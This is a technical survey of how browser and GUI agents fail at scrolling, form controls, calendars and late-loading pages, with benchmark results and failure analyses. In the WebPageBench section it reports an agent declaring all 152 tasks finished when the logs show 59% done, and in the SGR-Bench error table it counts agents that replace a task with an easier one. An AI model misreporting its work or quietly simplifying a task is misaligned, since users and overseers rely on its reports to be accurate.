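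Some errors leave no sign that a harness can detect. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes a system that revises its own harness after studying failed attempts. Its early revisions dealt with failures that left clear traces, such as invalid requests, repeated actions and unsaved files. The remaining errors increasingly came from actions that worked but were applied to the wrong object. If an agent picks 15 March instead of 14 March on the ticket page, the click registers, the calendar closes and a date appears in the field. The harness correctly reports a change, and the agent goes on to search for trains on the wrong day.

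## Scrolling and uncovering content that is not in view

An agent can place every click correctly and still fail because the model never received the information it needed. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) describes a typical set-up for an agent that works from screenshots. Each screenshot shows an area 1,280 pixels wide and 1,200 high, starting at the top of the page, and each scroll moves the view by 600 pixels. Covering a page 6,000 pixels high would take eight scrolls and produce nine overlapping views. If the harness keeps only the five latest screenshots, as Han's does, the first four views are gone by the time the agent reaches the bottom, and it can compare prices from the top of the page only if it wrote them down.

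Reading tools avoid most of these problems. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a text browser for research agents that stores each page and marks the agent's place with a cursor. The agent can search the open page for keywords and jump to the matching line. Moving the cursor does not affect the website, whereas scrolling a live page can change its content.

### Four kinds of content out of view

| Case | What the DOM contains | What the agent must do |
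|---|---|---|
| Content below the viewport | All of it | Scroll, unless it receives the text of the whole page |
| Content that loads on scrolling | Only what has loaded so far | Scroll, wait and look again until nothing more arrives |
| A long list that keeps only its visible rows | The rows on or near the screen | Scroll in stages and record the rows along the way |
| A panel with its own scrollbar | Usually everything in the panel | Scroll with the pointer over the panel |

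News feeds and shop listings often load more items as the user scrolls, which is called lazy loading. In very long lists, where thousands of rows would slow the browser down, a script removes rows as they leave the screen and creates new ones. If a page contains a panel that scrolls separately, the same scroll command can move either the page or the panel, because the browser normally scrolls whatever is under the pointer.

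*EnvHarness* (2026) describes an agent on WebArena that answered without scrolling and missed results further down the page. The remedy is for the agent to scroll to the bottom, so that the page loads the rest, and then read the DOM again. This works for lazy loading, but on a list that keeps only its visible rows in the DOM, it would return the end of the list without the beginning.

### A cheap ticket the agent never sees

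Suppose the task is to find a train to Newbury for under £20. The ticket page lists twelve trains by departure time in a panel 300 pixels high, with each row 100 pixels high. The first three trains cost £38, £41 and £35. The only train under £20 is the sixth, at £12.

1. After the search, the agent's screenshot shows the first three trains.
2. The agent scrolls down with the pointer in the page's margin. The whole page moves, but the panel still shows the same three trains.
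3. The agent reaches the bottom of the page and notes that it has checked everything.
4. It reports that there is no ticket under £20.

Every action would work, and the harness would correctly report that the page had moved. Scrolling the panel might not help either, because a 600-pixel scroll would jump from the first three rows to rows seven to nine, skipping the sixth. An agent with the text of the whole DOM would find the £12 fare immediately if the panel kept all twelve rows there. If a script kept only the three visible rows, the fare would be missing even though the text looked complete.

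*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent this kind of mistake by giving the agent a note on whether the page can scroll further. If it can, the agent treats a missing control as possibly out of view; otherwise, it takes the absence as stronger evidence that the control doesn't exist. On the ticket page, the note would also have to cover the panel, because nine trains are still out of view when the page reaches its end.

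### Hovering, tabs and filters

Some content appears only after an action other than scrolling, such as hovering. A chart may show a bar's exact value only while the pointer rests on it. Once Han's agent had a hover action and accurate click positions, it solved four of five tasks that needed such values, up from none. In *UI-CUBE*, a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, agents often failed to find the right icon when they had to hover over it to learn its purpose (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025).

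Opening a tab may display text already in the DOM or fetch new text from the server. Setting a filter usually changes which records the site returns, but the new records may not appear until the agent presses a button. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that entered the dates for a sales report but stopped before running it.

Filters can also replace a lot of scrolling. *EnvHarness* describes an agent that counted orders by hand across several pages and lost track, when it could have filtered them by date and status.

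### SGR-Bench: finding the right site and the wrong records

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SGR-Bench*, tested search agents on answers that stay out of reach until someone sets a site's controls correctly. They call this state-gated retrieval. Let *V*(*W*, *s*) be what website *W* shows when its filters, views and other controls are in state *s*. The evidence for the answer, *E*, is missing from the default state. The agent must find a sequence of settings that together expose it:

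*E* ⊆ *V*(*W*, *s*₁) ∪ *V*(*W*, *s*₂) ∪ … ∪ *V*(*W*, *s*ₖ)

What the agent finds in one state often determines the setting it needs next.

The benchmark has 100 tasks based on 12 public data sources, including water-quality records, US census data and a database of reptile species. The questions don't name the website, and the answers are tables with a median of four rows. Each problem comes in two versions, one that spells out the steps and one that gives only the goal. Reviewers removed tasks with obvious shortcuts. They also removed tasks that a baseline model solved easily or made no progress on, so the scores are for a deliberately difficult set of tasks.

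Li and colleagues scored the tables in two main ways. Item-F1 gives credit for each correct field:

Item-F1 = 2 × correct fields ÷ (fields in the reference + fields in the agent's answer)

Row-F1 applies the same formula to rows and counts a row as correct only if every field in it is correct. Suppose the reference answer has four trains with three fields each, and an agent lists the right trains and times but gets every fare wrong. Its Item-F1 is 2 × 8 ÷ (12 + 12), or 67%, and its Row-F1 is zero.

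| System | Item-F1 | Row-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2% | 43.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 54.2% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 36.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 29.9% | 10.3% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 29.9% | 20.5% |
| Google Search AI Mode | 14.9% | 2.4% |

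Spelling out the steps made little difference, raising average Item-F1 by 1.9 points and lowering Row-F1 by 2.2. The type of source mattered more. Average Item-F1 was 63.1% on scholarly archives but only 34.3% on official statistics, where an answer may depend on several settings, such as region, period and population.

The researchers examined 176 attempts by eight systems on 22 tasks to find out where they went wrong. They attributed each of the 156 failures to the earliest error the agent could not recover from.

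| Error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Searching the wrong set of records, such as the wrong period or region | 37.2% |
| Applying the wrong rule or definition to a relevant source | 27.6% |
| Replacing the task with an easier one | 10.3% |
| Assembling the final answer incorrectly | 10.3% |
| Misreading a page | 7.7% |
| Failing to connect evidence from different steps | 7.1% |

One task began with a search of a US consumer complaints database for "medical OR doctor", which returns 585 complaints. Gemini searched for "medical bills OR doctors" instead and got 2,311. It did the rest of the analysis on the wrong complaints and scored zero. In another task, GPT-5.5 set the author, year and region filters correctly in a reptile database and scored 100%. Seed-2.0 Pro skipped that search, relied on snippets from a general search engine, and opened only 2 of the 12 species pages it needed, for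 an Item-F1 of 11.1%.

These errors are hard to notice because the values are often real. When an agent applied the wrong rule or definition, its average Item-F1 was still 52.5%, but its Row-F1 was 7.3%.

SGR-Bench provides less evidence about operating controls than its subject suggests. The eight systems whose attempts the researchers examined could search, fetch pages and read PDFs, but had no browser to click in. They could set a filter only where a web address or data query accepted it, and some failures may reflect that limit. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger control over interaction explains why these eight averaged 53.4% on Item-F1 while the three commercial products averaged 33.0%. That explanation is doubtful because none of the eight could operate a page.

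Agents with browsers have similar trouble, however. They applied the wrong filters on Online-Mind2Web and gave wrong answers from the right pages on WebRetriever. The shared difficulty seems to be knowing which settings the question requires and checking that they still apply when reading the answer.

### How scrolling goes wrong

Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's attempts at 165 WebArena tasks, with up to 25 steps each. After people corrected the automatic scores, 102 attempts counted as failures. In 32 of them (31.4%), the main cause was that the agent kept scrolling up and down without finding anything new or changing its approach. In another 13, the agent answered before it had the necessary evidence, and in 13 more it ran out of steps before reaching the right page or state. Only four failed mainly because a click had no effect.

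That harness may have been unusually prone to such loops. GPT-5.5 completed 38.2% of the tasks, a smaller share than *AgentOccam* did on the full WebArena set with a 2024 model. Small models have the same problem, though. *BrowserForge* sampled 100 live-site attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters and found that 20 ended in at least five scrolls in a row.

Agents also tend to scroll the wrong way. Cristescu and colleagues observed agents that kept scrolling down when the content they needed was further up. Training data may contribute. According to the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), 78.5% of the scrolls in the training part of AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, go down and only 10.6% go up. The test part has nearly the same balance, so it barely penalises the habit. A model that always scrolled down would choose the right direction in 78.2% of its scroll steps.

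Deciding to scroll is harder for agents than deciding to click. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) tested seven agents on 218 tasks and found that they were 47.3 percentage points less accurate at planning swipes, the touchscreen equivalent of scrolls, than at planning clicks. An agent can see what it is going to click, but to scroll it has to expect something useful to be out of view.

Overshooting and scrolling the wrong panel, the two errors in the ticket example, are harder to quantify. Gan and colleagues' 16 categories of failure include neither, so some of the loops and early answers they counted may have started with one of these errors.

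### What reduces the errors

The most direct remedy is to remove the need to scroll. *AgentOccam* took away the scroll action and gave the model the text of the whole page, because agents had been scrolling aimlessly when they couldn't see a link they needed. The change helped most on WebArena's GitLab and Reddit tasks. It raised the average input from 1,652 to 3,376 tokens per step and cut the average attempt from 13.3 to 12.7 steps. The earlier version had scrolled about once every two tasks, so the missing scrolls may account for most of the steps saved. The full text also can't include rows that the page hasn't loaded.

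A harness can do the scrolling for the model. *ScribeAgent* (2024) gives the model the full DOM, and if the chosen element is outside the viewport, the harness scrolls to it before acting. For long dropdowns, the agent types the name of the option it wants, which brings that option to the top of the list. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents by their behaviour, found that some agents jump straight to an element, while others scroll in several short bursts, as if examining each view in turn.

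Agents that work from screenshots need other help finding content that is out of view. Han's find-in-page action scrolls to the next match for a given text. With it, an agent completed in 12 steps a task that had failed at 40 steps without it. *Chart the Invisible* trains a model to mark the parts of a screen that scroll, and reports that this improves results on tasks that require exploration. *SwipeGen* (2026) identifies some of these areas from an Android app's layout code, and the others by asking a model to find lists, feeds and carousels in a screenshot.

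A higher screen resolution shows more of the page at once but makes small targets harder to hit. UiPath's agent, with GPT-5 as its planner, completed 17.9% of the complex tasks in *UI-CUBE* at 1024 by 768 pixels, 28.4% at 1920 by 1080, and 11.9% at 4K. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the drop at 4K to less accurate clicks. Less scrolling could explain the rise between the two lower resolutions, but they did not test this separately.

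Directions to the right page can also keep an agent from wandering. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written procedures, such as which report to open and which dates to enter. On the 20 tasks it completed only with this help, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. But it completed 14 other tasks only without the help, and the net gain of six could easily be due to chance. Some procedures were incomplete and led the agent to the wrong page.

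Stopping an agent because it scrolls too much can end useful work. Han's original template ended a task after ten scrolls in a row, which cut off an agent that was reading a long table. Han then applied the rule only when the page had also stopped changing, which recovered two of three test tasks. The new rule would probably miss the loops that Gan and colleagues found, because Han's record of a page includes its scroll position, which changes each time an agent scrolls up or down.

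## Filling in forms

The agent has to set a station, a number of passengers and a date before it can press Search on the ticket page. Each control responds to a different sequence of events, and the agent may not discover a mistake in any of them until the search returns the wrong trains.

### The station field

The station field, with its list of suggestions, works like this:

1. A click gives the field focus, which means that the browser sends key presses there.
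2. Each key press fires events, and the page's script draws a list of matching stations.
3. The user clicks "Newbury", or moves to it with the arrow keys and presses Enter.
4. The script writes the full name in the box and stores a code for the station, which the form later sends to the server.

If the agent's first click misses the box, its typing goes to whichever element has focus, or nowhere. Another common mistake is to type "Newbury" in full and move on without choosing it from the list. The box then contains the right word, but the script hasn't stored a station code. Some sites accept an exact match anyway, while others empty the box, report an error or keep the station from an earlier search.

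In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock websites that can detect this slip, including one for rail tickets and one for hotels. Each site logs an event when a control registers a choice. Choosing a city on the hotel site, for example, logs its identifier, name and country. A program then checks the log, not the screen, to decide whether the agent succeeded.

### The passenger dropdown

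A click on the passenger box opens a list. When the user picks "2", the browser changes the value and fires a `change` event. The box is a native dropdown, so the browser draws the open list on top of the page, outside the DOM. *ScaleCUA* (2025) points out that the screenshot functions of Playwright and Selenium, another automation library, leave such lists out. An agent that relies on those screenshots clicks the box, sees no list and may click again, which closes the list.

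The usual remedy is a separate action that sets a native dropdown's option without opening the list. *Avenir-Web* (2026) instructs the model to use such an action and never click the dropdown open. Han's harness has a similar tool.

Many sites replace the native dropdown with one made from ordinary page elements. These lists do appear in screenshots, but each site's version may work differently. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a flight-search site where the row for the departure airport contained the words "United States" and a narrow arrow. Clicking the words did nothing, and only the arrow opened the list.

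Some forms also use plus and minus buttons to set the number of passengers. Each press changes the current number by one, so if an agent changing it from one to two presses "plus" again because the page was slow to respond, the form ends up with three passengers.

*Affora* (2026) found that large changes to a control's appearance did not hurt agents' performance as long as the roles and names in its code stayed the same. But these agents received a numbered list of targets, so the result may not hold for agents that must find controls by sight.

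### The calendar

To enter 14 March in a calendar that opens on January, an agent needs four or five actions: it has to click the date field, press "next month" twice, click the 14 and, on some calendars, press "OK". Clicking outside the calendar closes it without setting a date, and clicking a neighbouring day sets the wrong one. On calendars for return trips, the first click sets the outward date and the second sets the return, so an agent that clicks again to correct the first date may set the second one instead.

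Small cells make these slips more likely. When Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 on calendars like those in Google Forms, it often failed to select the right day and sometimes kept trying for several minutes. He thinks this happened because a 24-pixel cell is hard to click from a screenshot, though he had to infer how Atlas worked from its behaviour.

*ClawBench* (2026) describes two attempts to propose meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. One agent completed the task by clicking each date and typing a time. In the other attempt, GPT-5.4 did not treat the calendar's cells as usable controls and tried about a dozen ways of setting them by script, none of which registered a time. It stopped after 47 turns and offered to use a different scheduling site.

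### Values set by script

A script can change the value shown in a field without changing the value the page uses, because the page often keeps its own copy. Frameworks such as React, a popular library for building web pages, hold form data in memory as well as in the DOM, and typically update the copy in memory when a field fires an event. If a script changes the passenger box from 1 to 2 without firing an event, the box shows 2, but the copy in memory is still 1, so the page searches for one passenger.

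*RunAgent SuperBrowser* avoids this by setting the value and then firing a `change` event. On a Chase bank retirement calculator, the slider was in a shadow DOM within an iframe from another address. The harness had to reach inside both to fire the event; otherwise, the calculator did not receive the new value.

### Required fields, formats and distant errors

Validation is the set of checks a form's contents must pass before the site accepts them. If a field marked `required` is empty, the browser blocks submission and shows a warning. The browser draws this warning itself, so, like the dropdown list, it may be missing from a screenshot. The page's scripts can run further checks when the user leaves a field or presses the submit button, and the server can run more after the form is submitted.

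Agents have trouble with input formats because the page may not state them. The mock rail site in *WebPageBench* can ask for the date through a calendar, a native date field or plain text in the form DD.MM.YYYY. With the last two, the agent has to convert "4 October 2026" into numbers. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *CI4A* that such rules may be visible neither on the screen nor in the DOM, so the model has to guess. A wrong guess is easiest to repair when the site rejects it. But if the agent types 04/10/2026 into a field that puts the month first, the site accepts it as 10 April and shows no error.

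Some answers change the rest of the form. On many travel sites, adding a child brings up a box for the child's age, and choosing a new destination may clear the date. An agent that planned all its entries from one observation is then working from an outdated view of the form. According to Skyvern, some agents discard the rest of a planned batch whenever the page changes, which takes more steps but avoids typing into the wrong fields. *CLAIRE* (2026), on administrative forms in healthcare, treats controlling a changing form as a separate problem from matching information to fields.

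Error messages can appear far from their cause. If the return date is earlier than the outward date, the page may mark the return date in red even though the agent's mistake was in the outward date. A general message such as "Please check your details" may appear at the top of the page while the agent is viewing the bottom.

It can also be hard to tell from the code which field a message belongs to. In Vardanyan's example of a field for a weight in kilograms, the message "This is a required question" comes after the field's many containers, and only an identifier links the two. Because of that identifier, the message appears in the accessibility tree as the field's description. Without the identifier, the tree would still contain the message but wouldn't show which question was unanswered.

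### How a complete form can still be wrong

Validation can check that a value is allowed, but not that the user wanted it. If an agent selects Newport instead of Newbury, the form accepts it because both are valid stations. The passenger box starts at 1, so an agent that forgets to change it also gets no error. The text in a field can also differ from the value the page has stored, for example when an agent types a station name but doesn't select it from the suggestions.

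Many controls also require a choice to be confirmed before it takes effect. A calendar may highlight 14 March while the form keeps the old date until someone presses "Apply". A screenshot taken before then can make the new date look as if it has already been entered.

Some harnesses, including Han's, read a field back after filling it. This catches text that never reached the field, but it won't catch a wrong station and may not reveal that the page's memory holds an outdated copy.

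On *WebPageBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna declared all 152 tasks finished when it ran in a harness called OpenManus, but according to the log it had completed only 59% of them. In another harness, OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 63.8% of the tasks and succeeded in 62.5%. The reliability of an agent's reports therefore depends partly on the harness. The benchmark's scoring is deliberately strict. One rail task has seven conditions, and an agent that meets six but chooses the wrong type of ticket scores zero.

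### WebSuite and the first diagnosis

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024), the first benchmark designed to trace web agents' failures to particular actions, gave an early sign that forms were a weak point. Li and Waldo built web pages whose controls recorded every interaction. They tested the controls separately and as part of a small shop, running each task eight times with two agents, natbot (a text-based agent from 2022) and SeeAct.

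Natbot could operate each part of a form but had difficulty carrying out the whole sequence. When tested on separate controls, it typed text, dates and phone numbers and set dropdowns correctly in every run. It completed a complex form in only one of eight attempts. In the shop, it found the right laptop and added it to the cart every time, but filled in the delivery address correctly in only one of eight runs.

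SeeAct typed text correctly in every run but never managed to set a dropdown, which contributed to its score of zero on the complex form.

In another failure, unrelated to operating controls, natbot was asked to show orders from the USA but filtered the customers' names for "USA" instead of the countries. The exact percentages mean little because the study used only eight runs per task and very plain pages, but it separated errors that an overall success rate would have combined.

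### Knowing the answer but missing the field

*FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six general-purpose models fill in web forms from screenshots. Its 25 forms include job applications, loan requests and insurance claims, and are paired with documents containing the answers, for a total of 13,800 field values. Each model received a click score for selecting the right element and a separate value score for producing the right content.

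| Field type | Best click score of the six models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, values | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 4.6% | 98.7% | 95.2% |
| Dropdown | 1.7% | 99.0% | 66.2% |
| Checkbox | 0% | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| Radio button (one choice from several) | 0% | 52.6% | 97.9% |
| Date | 0% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The models usually produced the right values but almost never clicked in the right place. The test's design exaggerates this gap. A value counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if it never reached the form. The models also had to write all the actions for a page at once, so they could not look at an open dropdown before choosing from it or correct a missed click. The near-zero click scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that checks the page after every action would perform.

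*FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on printable forms, where an agent has to place text on an image of the page. These forms have no controls or validation, so they test only part of what a web form requires. Claude 4 filled in 4.5% of fields correctly on average when it had to work out where to place the text itself, and 23.0% when a small added model located each field by name. Anthropic's computer-use agent averaged 21.1% using an online image editor, with a limit of five minutes per page.

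Agents did much better when they could work step by step on real web pages. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 438 short tasks on recorded websites that agents can operate offline. Some involve filling in forms, such as choosing two travel dates or selecting three adults and a child of 14, while others cover menus, spreadsheets and scrolling. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the 200 test tasks, at 64.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59.8% and GPT-5 at 51.3%.

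That leaves over a third of the test tasks unsolved, but people also fail some tasks of this kind. On 60 easier tasks from real sites, three people averaged 87.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.7%. Srivastava and colleagues trained an open model further by letting it practise on artificial pages, and it got better at filling in forms and choosing dates. They attribute the improvement partly to more accurate clicks on small targets such as calendar days.

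### Scores for each kind of control

The most detailed results come from Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*. They tested 97 kinds of control with 30 tasks each, using three common libraries from which developers assemble web pages. A program checked the final state, so a draft choice did not count. People needed 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task on average, while agents had up to 20 steps. These are some of the averages for six models, each of which ran the tasks in four different set-ups:

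| Control | Agents' success rate | Steps a person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Range of dates and times | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Native dropdown | 53.1% | 1.4 |
| All date and time controls | 71.2% | – |
| Checkboxes, switches and similar choices | 86.3% | – |

The low score on the native dropdown stands out because a person can set one in a step or two. The score may be low partly because dropdown lists can be missing from the screenshot, as *ScaleCUA* describes. Entering a range of dates and times, by contrast, is laborious for people too.

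Success rates varied widely between set-ups. On date and time controls, agents succeeded in 59.4% of tasks using screenshots alone, 76.2% with the accessibility tree as well, and 83.4% with Browser Use. Browser Use also allowed up to four actions per step, so better information isn't the only reason for its advantage. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with Browser Use, completed 95.2% of all the tasks.

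Guan and colleagues then classified the failures in two ways. They used a program to sort 8,864 failed attempts from five models, and they used GPT-5.4 to review 2,752 failures from one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither set includes the runs with Browser Use.

| Main cause of failure | Five models | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a slider or meter inaccurately | 20.2% | Not counted separately |
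| Losing an open menu, editor or selection before finishing | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Leaving out the confirming step | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Acting on the wrong element | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repeating actions without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Not knowing how the control works | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Failing to drag something | 4.3% | Not counted separately |
| Entering the wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

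The two classifications differ on which operating error was most common, partly because the program started with an assumption based on the type of control. In both, wrong values account for fewer than 4% of failures.

### Which kind of error dominates

The models tested in *ComponentBench* failed far more often at operating the control than at choosing the right value. But the instructions usually supplied the value, as in "filter Payment status to Late", so the agents had few chances to choose a wrong one. On a real form, an agent may have to work out from a CV whether an internship counts as employment, or which of two addresses is current.

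Tests that include this kind of work found more errors in the information entered. In *FormFactory*, five of the six models got at least 94% of short text values right on single fields, but their value scores on whole forms were between 58% and 73%. Scores fell as forms grew longer. In *FormGym*, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude on car-loan applications fell by around half when most of the applicant's details came from an image of another form instead of plain text.

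Making controls easier to operate also helps show how much they limit agents' performance. Qiu and colleagues rewrote 23 kinds of control so that an agent could, for example, set a date with one command instead of a series of clicks. Their agent with GPT-5 completed 86.3% of 182 tasks from a rebuilt version of WebArena, averaging 4.7 steps. The best existing agent with the same model completed 70.3%, averaging 10.4 steps. Part of the gain came from extra data rather than easier operation, because the new controls also gave the agent information that the page would normally hide, such as rows it had not yet displayed.

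Newer models seem to have less trouble with ordinary controls. On *WebPageBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash in its best harness passed all four tasks that were mainly about dates and all four that were mainly about choosing from a list, but only two of the four payment tasks. These are too few tasks to rank the controls by difficulty. The office tests by Artificial Analysis are stronger evidence, since misreading the screen hurt the leading models' results more than errors in clicking or typing did.

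Wrong information therefore probably causes a larger share of the errors that the strongest models make on familiar forms, though these models make far fewer errors there. Operating errors still make up most errors for weaker models and for unusual controls. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the main *ComponentBench* test, completed only 65.4% of a harder set of 912 tasks when working from screenshots alone.

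## Pages that load late, change or interrupt

After the agent presses Search on the ticket page, the page keeps changing. Train times arrive a few seconds later, fares update, and a cookie banner may slide over the results. The model is choosing its next action from an observation the harness made before these changes. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds, and the longest was 13.23 seconds.

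### A click on the wrong train

Suppose the results page lists trains by departure time, and the cheapest costs £12.

| Seconds after the screenshot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The harness takes a screenshot. The £12 train is in the third row, and its "Select" button is at (900, 460). |
| 3 | Fares from a second rail company arrive. The page inserts a £38 train in the third row, and the £12 train moves down to the fourth. |
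| 6 | The model replies with a click at (900, 460). |
| 6.1 | The click lands on the "Select" button of the £38 train. |
| 8 | The next screenshot shows a seat plan for the wrong train. |

The model chose the right train and aimed accurately. Playwright's checks would not have caught the error, because the button at that point was visible, still and ready for input.

A model that only reads a fetched copy of a page avoids most of these problems because it doesn't act on the page. If the list changes while the model is reading, its answer may be out of date or incomplete, but it won't have selected the wrong train.

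Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four errors of timing, which need different remedies:

- **Missed:** a notice appears and vanishes between two screenshots, so the agent needs to watch the page continuously.
- **Stale:** the harness already has a newer screenshot, but the model is still working from the old one.
- **Invalidated:** the page changes after the model's decision is final but before the click arrives.
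- **Late:** the action was right but arrives after the chance has gone, for example when a login code has expired. Only a faster response helps.

Researchers tested agents on small tasks that could either pause while the model was processing or keep running. In one task, a banner appeared after two seconds and moved the button the agent was about to click. The original click missed in all 100 trials. When the harness used a newer screenshot to correct the position, without calling the model again, the click hit in all 100.

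Starting the decision again from a new screenshot worked only if the page then stayed still. When a target jumped once and stopped, restarting succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. When it drifted slowly, the original click still hit every time, but restarting took so long that every new click missed. Web pages usually behave more like the target that jumped once, since late content tends to move things once. Correcting the click's position is faster than restarting, but it required code written for each task, and it can't help when the right action has changed.

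These tasks were designed to make the change fall within the delay, so they show how the errors happen but not how often. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) estimated how often they happen on 100 ordinary OSWorld tasks. With the benchmark's usual fixed pauses, 17.4% of an agent's steps were stale, meaning that a change on the screen had undermined the action before it ran. In 9.6% of steps, the harness took its next screenshot before the screen was ready. Only nine of the tasks were purely browser-based, so the rates on live websites could be quite different.

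The missed notices are harder to count. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that agents typically take one screenshot every three to five seconds, and that many short notices disappear sooner. Li and Shi's method captures extra frames between steps and has the model write brief notes on them. In one task, reviews rotated through a panel one at a time, and the agent used its notes to count how many contained the word "excellent". Li and Shi report large gains on tasks with moving or spoken content. But when Su and colleagues tried the method on 49 such tasks, without sound or the list of page elements it normally supplies, it scored 37.4%, while ordinary screenshots scored 39.5%.

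### When a reference goes stale

An agent that chooses elements by reference, such as e14 for the "Select" button beside the £12 fare, doesn't depend on the button's position. It may still fail, depending on how the page redraws the list.

If the script deletes the old rows and creates new ones, e14 no longer refers to an element on the page. Selenium reports this as a "stale element reference", and the agent has to observe the page again. If the script instead keeps the old buttons and rewrites the text beside them, e14 still works but now selects the £38 train. The same happens if the harness has stored only "the third Select button". The error is the better outcome because the agent has not yet done anything wrong on the site.

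Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, compared agents that click at coordinates with agents that click on elements. They ran ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built cases and five real websites where the page changes between observation and action. On the eBay and Amazon home pages, the agents had to open a particular promotion in a rotating panel. The seven agents that clicked at coordinates opened the wrong one on both sites. The three that clicked on elements avoided this error, both there and in the three purpose-built cases where the layout changed.

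References didn't prevent errors when the content changed but the button stayed the same. In one constructed case, agents were told to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. All ten agents bought it. All ten also reported outdated prices from Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and entered values in Google Sheets that conflicted with other people's edits. Reporting an outdated share price is a mild error that static reading also produces, whereas buying the ticket costs money. The study shows that common agents make these errors, but its cases were chosen to produce them, so it doesn't measure how often they occur in everyday use.

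### Deciding when a page is ready

A page can look finished before its main content has arrived. The ticket page might display its heading and filters immediately and the trains four seconds later. Harnesses use several rules to decide when to take the next observation, and each fails in some cases.

| The harness continues when | Case it misses | Where it waits too long |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Results that take longer than the delay | Any fast page |
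| The network has been quiet for a moment | Data that has arrived but isn't on the page yet, or that the server sends later | Pages whose adverts or trackers keep sending requests |
| The DOM has stopped changing | A "Loading" message that stays the same while the server works | Pages with a clock or countdown |

A harness can also wait for a specific item to appear, such as the first train time. That requires knowing what the site will display, and the first train may appear before the cheapest one.

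Fixed delays are common, but their length varies. Su and colleagues found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld pause for anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. Pasupuleti and colleagues observed that browser scripts written by language models consistently allow too little time for pages to respond, and often click and then check the result immediately. Adding waits after page loads, clicks and form submissions cut timing failures from 25% to 5%. Of the failures that remained in their system, 42% (only about five cases) came from content that the server sent later over an open connection, at a time the agent could not predict.

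Su and colleagues replaced the fixed pause with NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen. Once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds, NightWatch classifies the page as settled or still loading, and the harness takes a new screenshot if the page has settled. To train the model to distinguish a finished page from one that has only paused, the researchers labelled still screens in recordings as settled only if nothing changed during the next second.

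On OSWorld, NightWatch and its related checks reduced early screenshots from 9.6% to 2.6% of steps and stale actions from 17.4% to 8.3%. They also cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by a third, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. On these mostly static tasks, bad timing seems to have slowed the agent more often than it made the agent fail. On 49 web tasks with changing content, success stayed at 34.7% with one model and rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with another. That rise is about as large as the variation between runs, so it could be due to chance.

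### Checking again before acting

Waiting can't prevent changes that happen while the model is generating its reply. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a check immediately before each action. During that time, the browser records every change to the page's elements, text and layout. When the model replies, the harness carries out the action if the record is empty, and otherwise cancels it and alerts the user.

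They added the check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. With the check, the agent never acted on an outdated page in ten runs of each case. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions had no effect. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while a model typically spends 5 to 15 seconds reasoning. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click.

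An agent that avoids a wrong action may still fail to finish the task. The check stops the agent after any recorded change, including a new advert in the margin, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary sites will trigger it unnecessarily. A page that updates every second could block the agent altogether.

Some evidence suggests that a crude check for changes can lower success on busy pages. Xu proposed comparing the screen before and after the model's reasoning, partly pixel by pixel, and having the agent decide again if the two differ. When Su and colleagues reproduced this check on the 49 changing web tasks, the agent succeeded on 33.3%, compared with 39.5% without it. They attribute the drop to the check being unable to distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affects the click. NightWatch checks for more specific changes, such as whether the target has moved or something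 new is covering it. With this check, the target had changed before 3.6% of the agent's targeted actions, compared with 15.9% without it.

### Slow connections and server errors

Sometimes the page doesn't arrive at all. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, simulated this with a program between the agent and the website that could delay or replace the site's responses. The program works with existing benchmarks without changing the sites or the agents. To simulate a network error, it waited ten seconds and returned an error page. To simulate a server error, it returned the code that a site sends when something has broken on its side. A person would usually reload the page in either case.

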